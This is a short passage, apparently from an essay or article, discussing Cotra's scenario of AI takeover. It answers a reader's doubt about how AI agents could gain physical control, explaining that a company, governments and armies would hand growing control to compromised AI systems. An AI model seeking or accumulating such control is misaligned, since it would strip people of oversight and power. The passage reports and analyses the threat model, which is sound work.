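Her percentage isn't based on a defined scale, so nobody can convert it into doublings. A reader of her post asked how the agents would then take physical control, and doubted that most of the possible means, such as robots or superhuman nanotechnology, would be available within six months. In Cotra's scenario, people would give the agents much of that control. The company would hand more and more of its work to the compromised systems, and governments and armies would come to depend on them too.
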